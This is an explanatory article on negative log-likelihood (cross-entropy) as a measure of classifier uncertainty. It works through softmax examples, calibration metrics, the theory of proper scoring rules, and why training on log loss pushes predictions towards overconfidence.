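# Negative log-likelihood as a measure of a classifier's uncertainty: what it rewards and how to read it

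## What negative log-likelihood measures and the terms needed to read it

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores a classifier's predicted probabilities. For each test case, it takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. The NLL is the average of these values over all test cases, in units called nats, and lower is better. Machine-learning papers also call it cross-entropy or log loss. Most classifiers learn by minimizing NLL on their training data, and researchers then evaluate them by computing it on unseen data. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the uncertainty of classifiers, uses NLL to train the models, to fit two correction constants on separate data, and to compare the results on a test set.

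A doctor or an engineer who acts on a classifier's output needs to know how far to trust each prediction. Researchers often also report a low NLL as evidence that the classifier's probabilities can be trusted. Critics doubt that a low NLL shows this, mainly because a more accurate classifier can have a lower NLL than a better-calibrated one.

### From logits to a loss

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cat, dog and fox. For one photograph the last layer of the network produces three raw numbers, the logits: 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Logits can have any size or sign, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

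pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum in the denominator runs over all classes, so that the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, which is 1 by default. With T = 1, the three exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, their sum is 23.80, and the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. With T = 2, the same logits give 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140, so the classifier still predicts a cat but with less confidence.

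The photograph does show a cat, so its one-hot label is (1, 0, 0), with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other. Cross-entropy multiplies each label entry by the logarithm of the matching probability, adds up the products and flips the sign. The dog and fox terms are zero, which leaves −ln 0.844 = 0.170. With a one-hot label, only the probability of the true class affects the loss, so the loss would have been the same if the classifier had put the remaining 0.156 entirely on dog. Labels can also be full probability vectors, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, and then every class with a non-zero entry contributes.

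Two more photographs complete a very small test set. The last column holds the Brier score, a different measure that comes up below.

| True class | P(cat) | P(dog) | P(fox) | Loss (nats) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.170 | 0.039 |
| Dog | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.511 | 0.260 |
| Fox | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 2.996 | 1.505 |
| Average | | | | 1.23 | 0.60 |

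The likelihood in the score's name is the product of the three true-class probabilities, 0.844 × 0.600 × 0.050 = 0.025. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by three gives the average log-probability, −1.23. Since exp(−1.23) is about 0.29, the classifier has the same score as one that gave the true class a probability of about 0.29 every time.

An NLL of 1.23 means little without reference values to compare it with. A classifier that gives probability 1 to the right class in every case scores 0, the best possible value. One that spreads its probability evenly over K classes scores ln K: 0.693 for two classes, 1.099 for three, 2.303 for ten and 6.908 for a thousand. If the true class receives probability 0 in even one case, the average is infinite. The classifier in the table got two of the three photographs right but scores worse than an even guess, and the fox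 photograph accounts for about four fifths of its total loss.

When some classes are much more common than others, ln K is too lenient a baseline. If 90% of the photographs show cats and 10% show dogs, a classifier that always predicts those proportions has an NLL of 0.325. An NLL of 0.4 would therefore be poor on that test set but respectable on a balanced one.

Trained classifiers can score worse than an even guess. Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, tested eight ways of producing uncertainties for networks that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from optical pulse signals. Their two baseline networks scored 1.153 and 1.169 on this two-class task. An even guess scores 0.693, or 1 if the logarithm has base two, so both networks did worse in either unit. Both had still learned a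 good deal, since they correctly ranked a signal with the condition above one without it 81% and 84% of the time.

Papers calculate NLL in different ways, which can lead to mistaken comparisons. The formula in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026), a European guide for the same kind of pulse signal, adds up the losses without dividing by the number of cases, so the value grows with the test set. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler, 2026) sums over classes in its tasks where one input can have several labels. Before comparing NLLs from two papers, readers should check the averaging and the base of the logarithm.

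### Confidence, calibration and the neighbouring scores

A classifier predicts the class to which it gives the highest probability. Accuracy is the share of test cases in which that prediction is right, and confidence is the probability the classifier gives to its predicted class. In the table, the accuracy is 2/3, and the confidences are 0.844, 0.600 and 0.750, with a mean of 0.731. The NLL uses the probability given to the true class, which equals the confidence only when the prediction is right. For the fox photograph, the confidence is 0.750, but the loss depends on the 0.050 given to the true class.

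Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she announced an 80% chance of rain, on 30% of the days for which she announced 30%, and so on. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of ten predictions, each with a confidence of 0.7, of which seven are right. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, even though each one differs from its outcome by 0.3 or 0.7.

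With more than two classes, calibration can be defined more or less strictly. The weakest and most common definition requires only that confidence in the predicted class match accuracy. A stricter one applies to the probabilities of each class separately, and the strictest requires the whole probability vector to be right at once. Lane points out that the difference matters where a less likely outcome could do serious harm, since a decision may then depend on a probability that the weakest definition doesn't cover.

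A reliability diagram shows how well a classifier is calibrated. A researcher sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, points below it overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. One classifier can show both faults at different confidence levels. The blogger lars76 (2020) observes that weather forecasters put the observed frequency of the event on the vertical axis, whereas papers on neural networks usually put accuracy there, and recommends the forecasters' older practice.

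Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in that bin, N is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall into a bin with mean confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.80, and the other 40 fall into a bin with mean confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.65. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. ECE also has faults, such as its dependence on the choice of bins.

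The Brier score compares the whole probability vector with the one-hot label:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

where i runs over test cases and k over classes, and yᵢₖ is 1 if k is the true class of case i and 0 otherwise. For a single case it lies between 0 and 2. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) uses this form, while Valdenegro-Toro also divides by the number of classes, which would turn the 0.60 in the table into 0.20.

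The classifier in the table has a better Brier score than an even guess among three classes, which scores 0.667, but a worse NLL. The fox photograph causes this disagreement. Its Brier score is 1.505 and could never exceed 2, whereas its logarithmic loss grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which combines the answers of several language models, describes the Brier score as less sensitive than logarithmic loss to extremely small probabilities on the true answer.

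### What papers take the score to measure

Most papers define NLL in essentially the same way, but they differ a good deal in what they take it to show. *C-LoRA* (2025), on adapting large language models to provide uncertainty estimates, states that uncertainty quantification "is commonly assessed by NLL and ECE". *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025) goes further: "A lower NLL indicates better confidence calibration". Read literally, that sentence doesn't allow for a model lowering its NLL by getting more answers right.

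Other descriptions of NLL include correctness. *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* (2026), on networks that compute with spikes, states that "Unlike accuracy, NLL checks for both correctness and confidence". Bench and colleagues list NLL among their measures of how reliable an uncertainty estimate is, and write that it "captures both calibration and sharpness", where sharpness means how tightly the predicted probabilities concentrate. They recommend it for choosing between techniques because it reflects both predictive performance and reliability, a combination that a critic calls a confusion.

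Some papers report other measures alongside NLL. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), whose classifier separates real astronomical events from image artefacts, reports NLL, Brier score and ECE. It also tests whether the classifier's uncertainty tracks physical signs of difficulty, such as a weak signal relative to the noise, because the three scores alone do not settle this.

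### The question and three complaints

Does a lower NLL mean that a model's uncertainty is better? Bench and colleagues report results for two systems, one of which has a lower NLL than the other. One system averages several residual networks and rescales the result with a fitted temperature. The other averages many passes through a simpler network with parts of it randomly switched off, then remaps the probabilities to fit held-out data.

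| System | NLL | ECE | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged residual networks, fitted temperature | 0.692 | 0.075 | 86% |
| Simpler network, random switching-off, remapped | 0.734 | 0.048 | 82% |

The system with the lower NLL has the larger calibration error, but it also tells the two classes apart better. Whether its uncertainty is better depends on what one means by "uncertainty", and critics of NLL mean different things by it. Published discussions often merge their objections, although a person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

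The most common criticism of NLL is that it rewards accuracy. Lane writes that it conflates accuracy with calibration. Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) make much the same criticism in *UfM* for networks that estimate distance from camera images, a regression task, where the output is a number rather than a class. Kelen, Jung and Benczur, also writing about regression in *Quantification vs. Reduction*, argue more sharply that the usual comparisons can confuse describing uncertainty better with having less of it. In the photograph example, a model that learns to recognise foxes lowers its NLL even if it expresses doubt no better than before.

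Saran and colleagues provide some evidence from a comparison of three uncertainty methods on genomic data. They chose NLL and the Brier score "to evaluate the predictive uncertainty" and trained all the models to similar accuracy for a fair comparison, then reported that both scores "follow accuracy". One method, a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution for each of its weights, was less accurate than the others in some training runs, and those runs also had the highest NLL on the data with several labels per input. The pattern was looser on single-cell data, where all three methods had high and comparable accuracy. The Bayesian network still had the best NLL and an ensemble of separately trained networks the worst, so small differences in accuracy or something else must have separated them.

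Another criticism of NLL is that it rewards overconfidence. Harris and colleagues warn that minimising NLL can lead to overconfident predictions, since the loss penalises a low probability on the correct class and so pushes that probability too high. Bench and colleagues likewise note that overconfident predictions can lower the score. In the table, raising the probability of the true class from 0.844 to 0.99 for the cat photograph would cut its loss from 0.170 to 0.010. But *C-LoRA* points out that overconfidence in a wrong answer raises NLL. If the same overconfidence lowered the fox's true-class probability from 0.05 to 0.005, its loss would rise from 3.00 to 5.30. Whether NLL rewards overconfidence overall depends on which effect is larger on average, across the cases the classifier gets right and wrong. It also depends on whether NLL is used in training, where Harris and colleagues locate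 the pressure, or in testing on fresh data.

The broadest objection to NLL is that it carries no information about uncertainty at all. The simple version is that the softmax probabilities used to compute it "don't necessarily measure uncertainty", in lars76's words. A more careful version starts from a distinction, which Valdenegro-Toro explains at length, between uncertainty in the data, such as noisy labels, and uncertainty in the model, which shrinks as the model sees more training examples. A classifier may give cat and dog 50% each because the photograph is blurred or because the animal is unlike any it was trained on, and the probabilities alone don't show which.

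For the Bayesian network and one other method, Saran and colleagues ran each input through the model 100 times, then used the mean of the outputs as the prediction and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. NLL computed on the mean prediction does not depend on that standard deviation, so two methods with equal means and very different spreads would receive the same NLL. Saran and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct value to check the spread against, even in simple tasks. They therefore damaged the data in known ways, for example by swapping half the labels of two classes, and looked at whether the spread grew where the damage was.

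## Checking what a proper scoring rule guarantees

The usual defence of NLL is that it is a strictly proper scoring rule. The term has an exact definition, which guarantees less than the name suggests.

### Proper and strictly proper

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Let S(p, k) be the loss when a classifier reports the probability vector p and class k occurs. If the classes occur with true probabilities q, the expected loss of that report is

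S(p; q) = Σₖ qₖ S(p, k)

The rule is proper if S(q; q) ≤ S(p; q) for every p and q, meaning that no report has a lower expected loss than the truth. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q, so every other report does worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) gives the same definitions but treats scores as rewards, so its inequality is reversed. It traces the word "proper" to 1968 and the idea to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who also proposed the logarithmic score.

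The "true probabilities" depend on what the classifier receives, since a photograph itself either shows a cat or does not. Suppose a thousand photographs are so blurred that no classifier could tell them apart, and 700 of them show cats. Given what the classifier receives, the true probability of a cat is 0.7 for each photograph. Readers who doubt that such probabilities exist can let q stand for the forecaster's own beliefs. An exercise in *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, covers this version, in which a forecaster cannot expect to gain by announcing something other than what he believes. Du (2020) writes in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that propriety depends only on the scoring formula, so one can establish it without data.

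### The proof for log loss

For log loss, S(p, k) is −ln pₖ, and its expected value splits into two parts:

−Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ + Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ)

The term −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ is the entropy of q, written H(q). It measures how unpredictable the outcome is, from 0 when one class is certain to ln K when K classes are equally likely. It does not depend on p, so no choice of p can lower it. The remaining term, Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ), is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p, written KL(q‖p). It is the extra loss a forecaster should expect from reporting p instead of q.

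To finish the proof, one has to show that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = q. For every positive number x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Putting x = pₖ / qₖ for each class that can occur (qₖ > 0) gives

−KL(q‖p) = Σₖ qₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ) ≤ Σₖ qₖ (pₖ / qₖ − 1) = Σₖ pₖ − Σₖ qₖ ≤ 0

The last step holds because the qₖ sum to one and the pₖ, over the same classes, sum to at most one. Equality holds throughout only if pₖ = qₖ in every class, so the expected log loss reaches its minimum, H(q), only at p = q.

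Suppose there are two classes, and one has a true probability of 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 has an expected loss equal to the entropy, 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611. Reporting 0.5 gives an expected loss of 0.693, and reporting 0.9 gives 0.765. The divergences, computed separately, are 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082 and 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154. Adding each to 0.611 gives the same two losses.

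Even a forecaster that predicts the true probabilities has an expected loss of 0.611 here. When the inputs do not fully determine the class, no method can reach an expected NLL of zero, and the lowest attainable value varies between test sets.

Overconfidence raises the expected NLL on fresh data, contrary to the complaint that NLL rewards it. In the same example, moving the reported probability from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.251 in the 70% of cases where the event occurs and raises it by 1.099 in the other 30%, so the expected loss rises by 0.154.

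### Accuracy and absolute error

The table extends the example to three other scores. The true probability is again 0.7.

| Reported probability | Log loss | Brier score | Error rate | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The error rate, which is one minus accuracy, is 0.30 for every report above 0.5. (A report of exactly 0.5 counts as half an error.) No report scores better than the true probability, so accuracy is proper, but many reports tie with it, so accuracy is not strictly proper. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, explain that the score depends only on which side of the threshold a forecast falls, so forecasts of 51% and 99% score the same. Valdenegro-Toro lists accuracy among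 the scores that are not proper because his definition of "proper" requires the truth to be the only optimum. He and Gneiting and Raftery therefore differ only in terminology.

Absolute error isn't even weakly proper. It is the distance between the reported probability p and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so its expected value here is 0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p = 0.7 − 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 1, so a forecaster who knows that the probability is 0.7 does best by reporting 1. People who choose models by absolute error will therefore tend to choose overconfident ones.

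### Only the class that occurred counts

Statisticians call log loss a local score because it depends only on the probability given to the class that occurred. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. If a photograph shows a cat, the predictions (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) for cat, dog and fox have the same log loss, but their Brier scores are 0.18 and 0.135.

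A local score can still penalize errors in the other probabilities, since the other classes sometimes occur. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Reporting them truthfully gives an expected log loss of 0.802, while reporting (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) gives 0.819. Reporting (0.7, 0.3, 0) gives an infinite expected loss, because it assigns probability 0 to fox and one photograph in ten shows a fox.

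With two classes, absolute error is also local, since it equals one minus the probability given to the class that occurred. It uses the same information as log loss, so log loss must be proper because of the logarithm. Suppose the loss is a smooth function f of the probability given to the true class. The expected loss is then Σₖ qₖ f(pₖ), where the pₖ add up to one. For the minimum to lie at p = q, the products qₖ f′(qₖ) must be the same for all classes. With three or more classes, this can hold for every q only if x f′(x) is constant, so f must be a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. With two classes the condition is weaker, and other functions also satisfy it. In 1979 José Bernardo proved a similar result for forecasts of continuous quantities, as Gneiting and Raftery report.

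Statisticians disagree about whether a scoring rule should be local. Bernardo thought that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's final conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call this "subject to debate" and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give credit for near misses. Du agrees with Bernardo, because a non-local score can rank a forecast higher even though it gave the outcome less probability. The Brier score can do this when there are three classes. If a photograph shows a cat, the report (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) has a Brier score of 0.454, better than the 0.5 of (0.5, 0.5, 0), although it gave the cat a lower probability. Log loss can't do this, but it also can't distinguish a classifier that confuses cats with dogs from one that confuses cats with lorries, which matters in some applications.

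### Two imperfect forecasters

A scoring rule is proper if, for any one kind of case, no report has a better expected score than the true probabilities. A trained classifier never reports exactly the true probabilities, so researchers compare wrong forecasts with each other, and the definition doesn't specify how to rank those.

The forecaster with the lower expected log loss is not necessarily the better calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses a distribution that shows this. In half of the cases the event has a probability of 0.9, and in the other half 0.1. One forecaster always says 0.5. She is perfectly calibrated, because the event occurs half the time, and her expected log loss is 0.693. Another says 0.99 for the likely cases and 0.01 for the unlikely ones. He is overconfident by nine percentage points throughout,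 but his expected log loss is only 0.470 because he can tell the two kinds of case apart. If he instead says 0.9999 and 0.0001, his loss rises to 0.921, which is higher than hers, although his calibration error has only gone from 0.09 to about 0.10. Splitting the NLL into a calibration term and a refinement term shows which quality made the difference.

Two strictly proper scores can also rank two imperfect forecasts differently. In the table above, the reports of 0.5 and 0.9 tie on the Brier score but differ on log loss. The extra Brier score of a wrong report is its squared distance from the truth, which is 0.08 for both, whereas the extra log loss (the divergence) is nearly twice as large for 0.9 as for 0.5. Du gives an example with a continuous outcome that follows the standard bell curve, where one forecaster's curve is too wide and the other's is too narrow by the same factor. The wide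 forecast scores better on log loss, the narrow one scores better on the continuous ranked probability score, which weather forecasters often use, and the two tie on the spherical score. All three scores are strictly proper, so each would rank the correct curve first.

Proper scoring rules can also rank real forecasts differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency has a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But Dublin has the better log loss, 0.587, while the Korean agency's is infinite because it gave probability zero to something that happened. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, studied forecasts of world events and found that conclusions vary greatly with the rule. They suspect that earlier studies found little effect because those studies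 tried only a few popular rules.

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* shows that the choice of proper scoring rule does not affect how two forecasters rank if both use correctly specified models without estimation error and one's information contains the other's. Two neural networks trained on a finite dataset will rarely meet these conditions. According to *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024), strict propriety makes the true distribution the unique optimum but in general guarantees nothing about forecasts near it. Since the true distribution is unknown, the score alone cannot show whether a forecaster has reached the minimum.

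### A finite test set

The inequality in the definition concerns expected loss. On an actual test set, the better forecaster can lose.

Suppose ten events each have a true probability of 0.7. One forecaster reports 0.7 for all of them and a second reports 0.9. The second has the lower NLL if at least nine of the ten events occur, which has about a 15% chance. A third forecaster who reports 0.5 has a lower NLL than the first if at most six occur, which has about a 35% chance. With a hundred events, these chances fall to under 1% and about 2%. The guarantee in *Proper Scoring Rules* is therefore only that the better forecaster wins "in the long run", and Du notes that the number of past forecasts affects the significance of a comparison under any scoring rule. Two versions of a modern classifier usually differ by much less than the gap between 0.7 and 0.9, so comparing them takes far more cases.

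The report that minimises NLL on a finite sample can also differ from the true probability. If eight of the ten events occur, the constant report with the lowest NLL on those cases is the observed frequency, 0.8. A model that can fit each training photograph separately has a sample of one for each, so its training loss is lowest when it gives the recorded label a probability of 1. Minimising NLL on the training set can therefore produce one-hot predictions even where the true probability is 0.7.

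Rescaling the score can also weaken the guarantee. Forecasters often report a skill score, which is the improvement over a reference forecast divided by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For the Brier score, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows, so the problem mostly affects small test sets.

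### A restricted family of models

The proof above assumes that the forecaster can report any probability vector for any input. A real model can only produce the functions that its architecture allows, and the one with the lowest expected loss may be miscalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues show with a simple example that logistic regression can be miscalibrated even though it directly optimises log loss. They report that in 2023 the user guide of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, claimed that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it optimises this loss.

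Logistic regression for two classes and a single input x outputs σ(ax + b), where σ is the two-class version of softmax. This output is an S-shaped curve in x. In the example, half of the cases belong to class 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half belong to class 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Every case with x below −1 is class 0, every case with x above 1 is class 1, and the two classes are equally common in between. The true probability of class 1 therefore rises in two steps, from 0 to 0.5 at x = −1 and from 0.5 to 1 at x = 1.

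No S-curve can follow a staircase. The curve with the lowest expected log loss has b = 0 and a of about 1.45. At x = 0.5 it gives 0.67 where the truth is 0.5, and at x = 2 it gives 0.95 where the truth is 1, so it is overconfident in the middle and underconfident at the edges. The flat curve with a = 0 always says 0.5 and is perfectly calibrated. It belongs to the same family, and minimising log loss moves away from it:

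| Predictor | Expected log loss | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Best logistic curve | 0.42 | No |
| True staircase | 0.35 | Yes |

A low loss within the family does not guarantee calibration, but Błasiok and colleagues give a condition that does. For any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing lowers its expected loss. Post-processing means applying a function κ to the model's output without looking at the input again, for example changing every 0.67 to 0.5.

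Suppose the predictor is calibrated. Among the cases where it outputs v, the event occurs with frequency v, so by propriety, replacing v with any other value κ(v) cannot lower the expected loss. Averaging over all v shows that no post-processing function κ lowers the overall expected loss. Now suppose the predictor is not calibrated, so that for some outputs v the event occurs with a frequency other than v. Let κ replace each v with the actual frequency. By strict propriety, this lowers the expected loss wherever the two differ and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, so post-processing lowers the overall expected loss.

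In the logistic example, the right κ turns every output between 0.19 and 0.81 into 0.5, every lower output into 0 and every higher one into 1. This reduces the loss from 0.42 to 0.35. No κ reduces the flat predictor's loss. An NLL that relabelling can't improve therefore indicates good calibration, even if it is high. Judging a model's calibration from log loss means comparing the model with a relabelled version of itself rather than with another model. The proof covers two classes, and *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) extends the claim to any number of classes.

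Perfect calibration is too much to expect from a neural network, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They define the post-processing gap as the largest reduction in loss achievable by post-processing that changes the logit gradually and by at most 4. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which is the largest average of (outcome − prediction) × weight, where the weight lies between −1 and 1 and can vary only gradually with the prediction, so the measure needs no bins. For log loss, the gap is at least twice the square of this error. A gap of 0.01 nats, for example, limits the smooth calibration error to about 0.07. Because the limit is the square root of half the gap, it is fairly loose, and a loss that looks almost optimal can go with a calibration error that matters in practice.

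### Why some networks come out calibrated

These results suggest why calibration has varied across generations of neural networks trained to minimise a proper loss, usually cross-entropy. Błasiok and colleagues recount that small networks in the 2000s were well calibrated, that the image classifiers of around 2017 were not, and that many later ones are again.

A deep network can carry out a simple post-processing step with a few extra layers. If such a step would noticeably lower the loss, further training or a slightly deeper network should achieve the same reduction, so a well-trained deep network should have a small post-processing gap. Logistic regression can't add such a step, because its logit has to be a linear function of the inputs. Calibration, however, requires a small gap on test data, and training only reduces the loss on training data. The image classifiers of 2017 fitted small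 datasets perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their test loss. Current models learn from datasets so large that the two losses are nearly the same.

The paper describes the link to real networks as heuristic. It does not prove that ordinary training closes the gap, and its theorems leave out the difference between training and test data, although much of the explanation depends on that difference. It does prove a result for an idealised procedure that minimises squared loss plus λ times a complexity penalty. If a post-processing step never adds more than one unit of complexity and never takes the model outside the allowed family, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ.

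In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the idea on language models. For each question they sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris"), and used the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. They tested models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Base models, which have only learned to predict text by minimising log loss, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

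The theory predicts both failures. Instruction training with reinforcement learning no longer minimises a proper loss on text, so nothing pushes the gap towards zero. Step-by-step reasoning breaks a different condition. To correct its confidence in "Paris", a model has to adjust its first words, which it can only do if it can already estimate well how likely it is to end up at "Paris". The experiments support the prediction as a whole, but the theory still assumes that base models leave no easily learnable improvement unused, and this has only been partially proven.

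## Reading the score as predictions approach one-hot

Training on NLL tends to drive a classifier's outputs towards one-hot vectors, but on new cases an overconfident classifier has a higher expected NLL than a calibrated one with the same accuracy. Both effects follow from the shape of the logarithm. They differ because training averages the score over labels the classifier has already seen.

### The loss at its two ends

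If a classifier gives the true class probability p, its loss is −ln p. Near p = 1, the loss is approximately 1 − p, so raising p further can reduce it only slightly. As p approaches 0, the loss grows without limit, increasing by ln 10 ≈ 2.303 each time p shrinks by a factor of ten.

| Probability of the true class | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
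| 0.1 | 2.303 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 |

In a two-class problem, a classifier that raises its confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers its loss by 0.009 on each case it gets right and raises it by 2.303 on each case it gets wrong. The change lowers its average loss only if it makes fewer than one error in about 255 cases, that is, if its accuracy is above 99.6%.

The same asymmetry appears in the logits. Let m be the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other class, so that the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). This is close to e⁻ᵐ when m is large and positive, and close to −m when m is large and negative. Doubling all the logits therefore roughly squares the small loss on a confident correct prediction, making it even smaller, and roughly doubles the large loss on a confident wrong one.

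### The gradient and the size of the logits

Training changes the logits in the direction that lowers the loss, so the gradient shows where the outputs are heading. For one case, the loss is

ℓ = −z(true) + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where z(true) is the logit of the true class. The derivative of the second term with respect to zₖ is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the softmax probability pₖ. The first term contributes −1 if k is the true class and 0 otherwise. Together they give

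∂ℓ/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

that is, the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. For the cat photograph in the first section, the gradient is (0.844, 0.114, 0.042) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042), so a training step raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. For the misclassified fox it is (0.750, 0.200, −0.950). No entry can lie outside the range from −1 to 1, so a single bad case has a limited pull on the logits even though its loss has no limit.

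The gradient is zero only when the prediction equals the one-hot label. Softmax never produces an exact one-hot vector from finite logits, so the loss on any single labelled case can always be reduced further. When the classifier is right, multiplying all the logits by the same factor s > 1 reduces it. The derivative of the loss at s = 1 is Σₖ pₖzₖ − z(true), the average logit (weighted by the predicted probabilities) minus the logit of the true class. This is negative because the true class has the largest logit. Doubling the cat photograph's logits from (3, 1, 0) to (6, 2, 0) cuts its loss from 0.170 to 0.021, and tripling them cuts it to 0.003, without changing the predicted class.

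A misclassified case's loss grows without bound as the factor scaling the logits increases, so a classifier with some training errors has a best finite scale. A classifier with no training errors can always lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use this in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* to explain why larger networks are more overconfident.

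### How fast the logits grow

Mathematicians have worked out this growth for linear classifiers. Two classes are linearly separable if some weight vector w puts every training case on the correct side of the boundary. No finite w then minimises the training loss, because 2w always does better than w. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps of gradient descent the weights are

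w(t) = ŵ ln t + remainder

where ŵ points in the direction of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training cases. The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. They prove a matching result for more than two classes with softmax and cross-entropy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which restates the theorem, stresses the distinction between scale and direction: late in training, the weights keep growing while their direction slowly turns towards the maximum-margin separator.

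The margin m grows logarithmically with training time t because the slope of the loss shrinks exponentially as m grows. For a case that the classifier already gets right by a large margin, both the loss and the size of its slope are close to e⁻ᵐ. If m grows at the rate e⁻ᵐ, then m is about ln t and the loss is about 1/t. The training cases nearest the boundary have the smallest margins and therefore the largest slopes, so in the long run they alone determine the direction of the weights.

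A test case on the wrong side of the maximum-margin boundary, at the same distance as the nearest training cases, has m = −ln t if the remainder is ignored. Its loss is about 4.6 after 100 steps and about 9.2 after 10,000, while the loss on the nearest training cases falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. Soudry and colleagues prove that the validation loss grows at least in proportion to ln t if even one validation case is on the wrong side.

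The theorem covers linear classifiers trained with plain gradient descent. It extends to the last layer of a deep network if that layer's input features stop changing and separate the classes. In one of the paper's experiments, training with Adam also reached zero training error, but the weights did not converge to the maximum-margin direction.

### Fresh cases

An overconfident network can look well calibrated on its own training set, because if it gets every training case right with a confidence near 1, its confidence matches its accuracy. Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020) observe in *Calibration of Neural Networks Using Splines* that a classifier is typically very close to calibrated on its training set but may be substantially miscalibrated on other data. Their example is a 40-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). It was right on 92.4% of the test images,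 and its confidence was about 5.5 percentage points too high.

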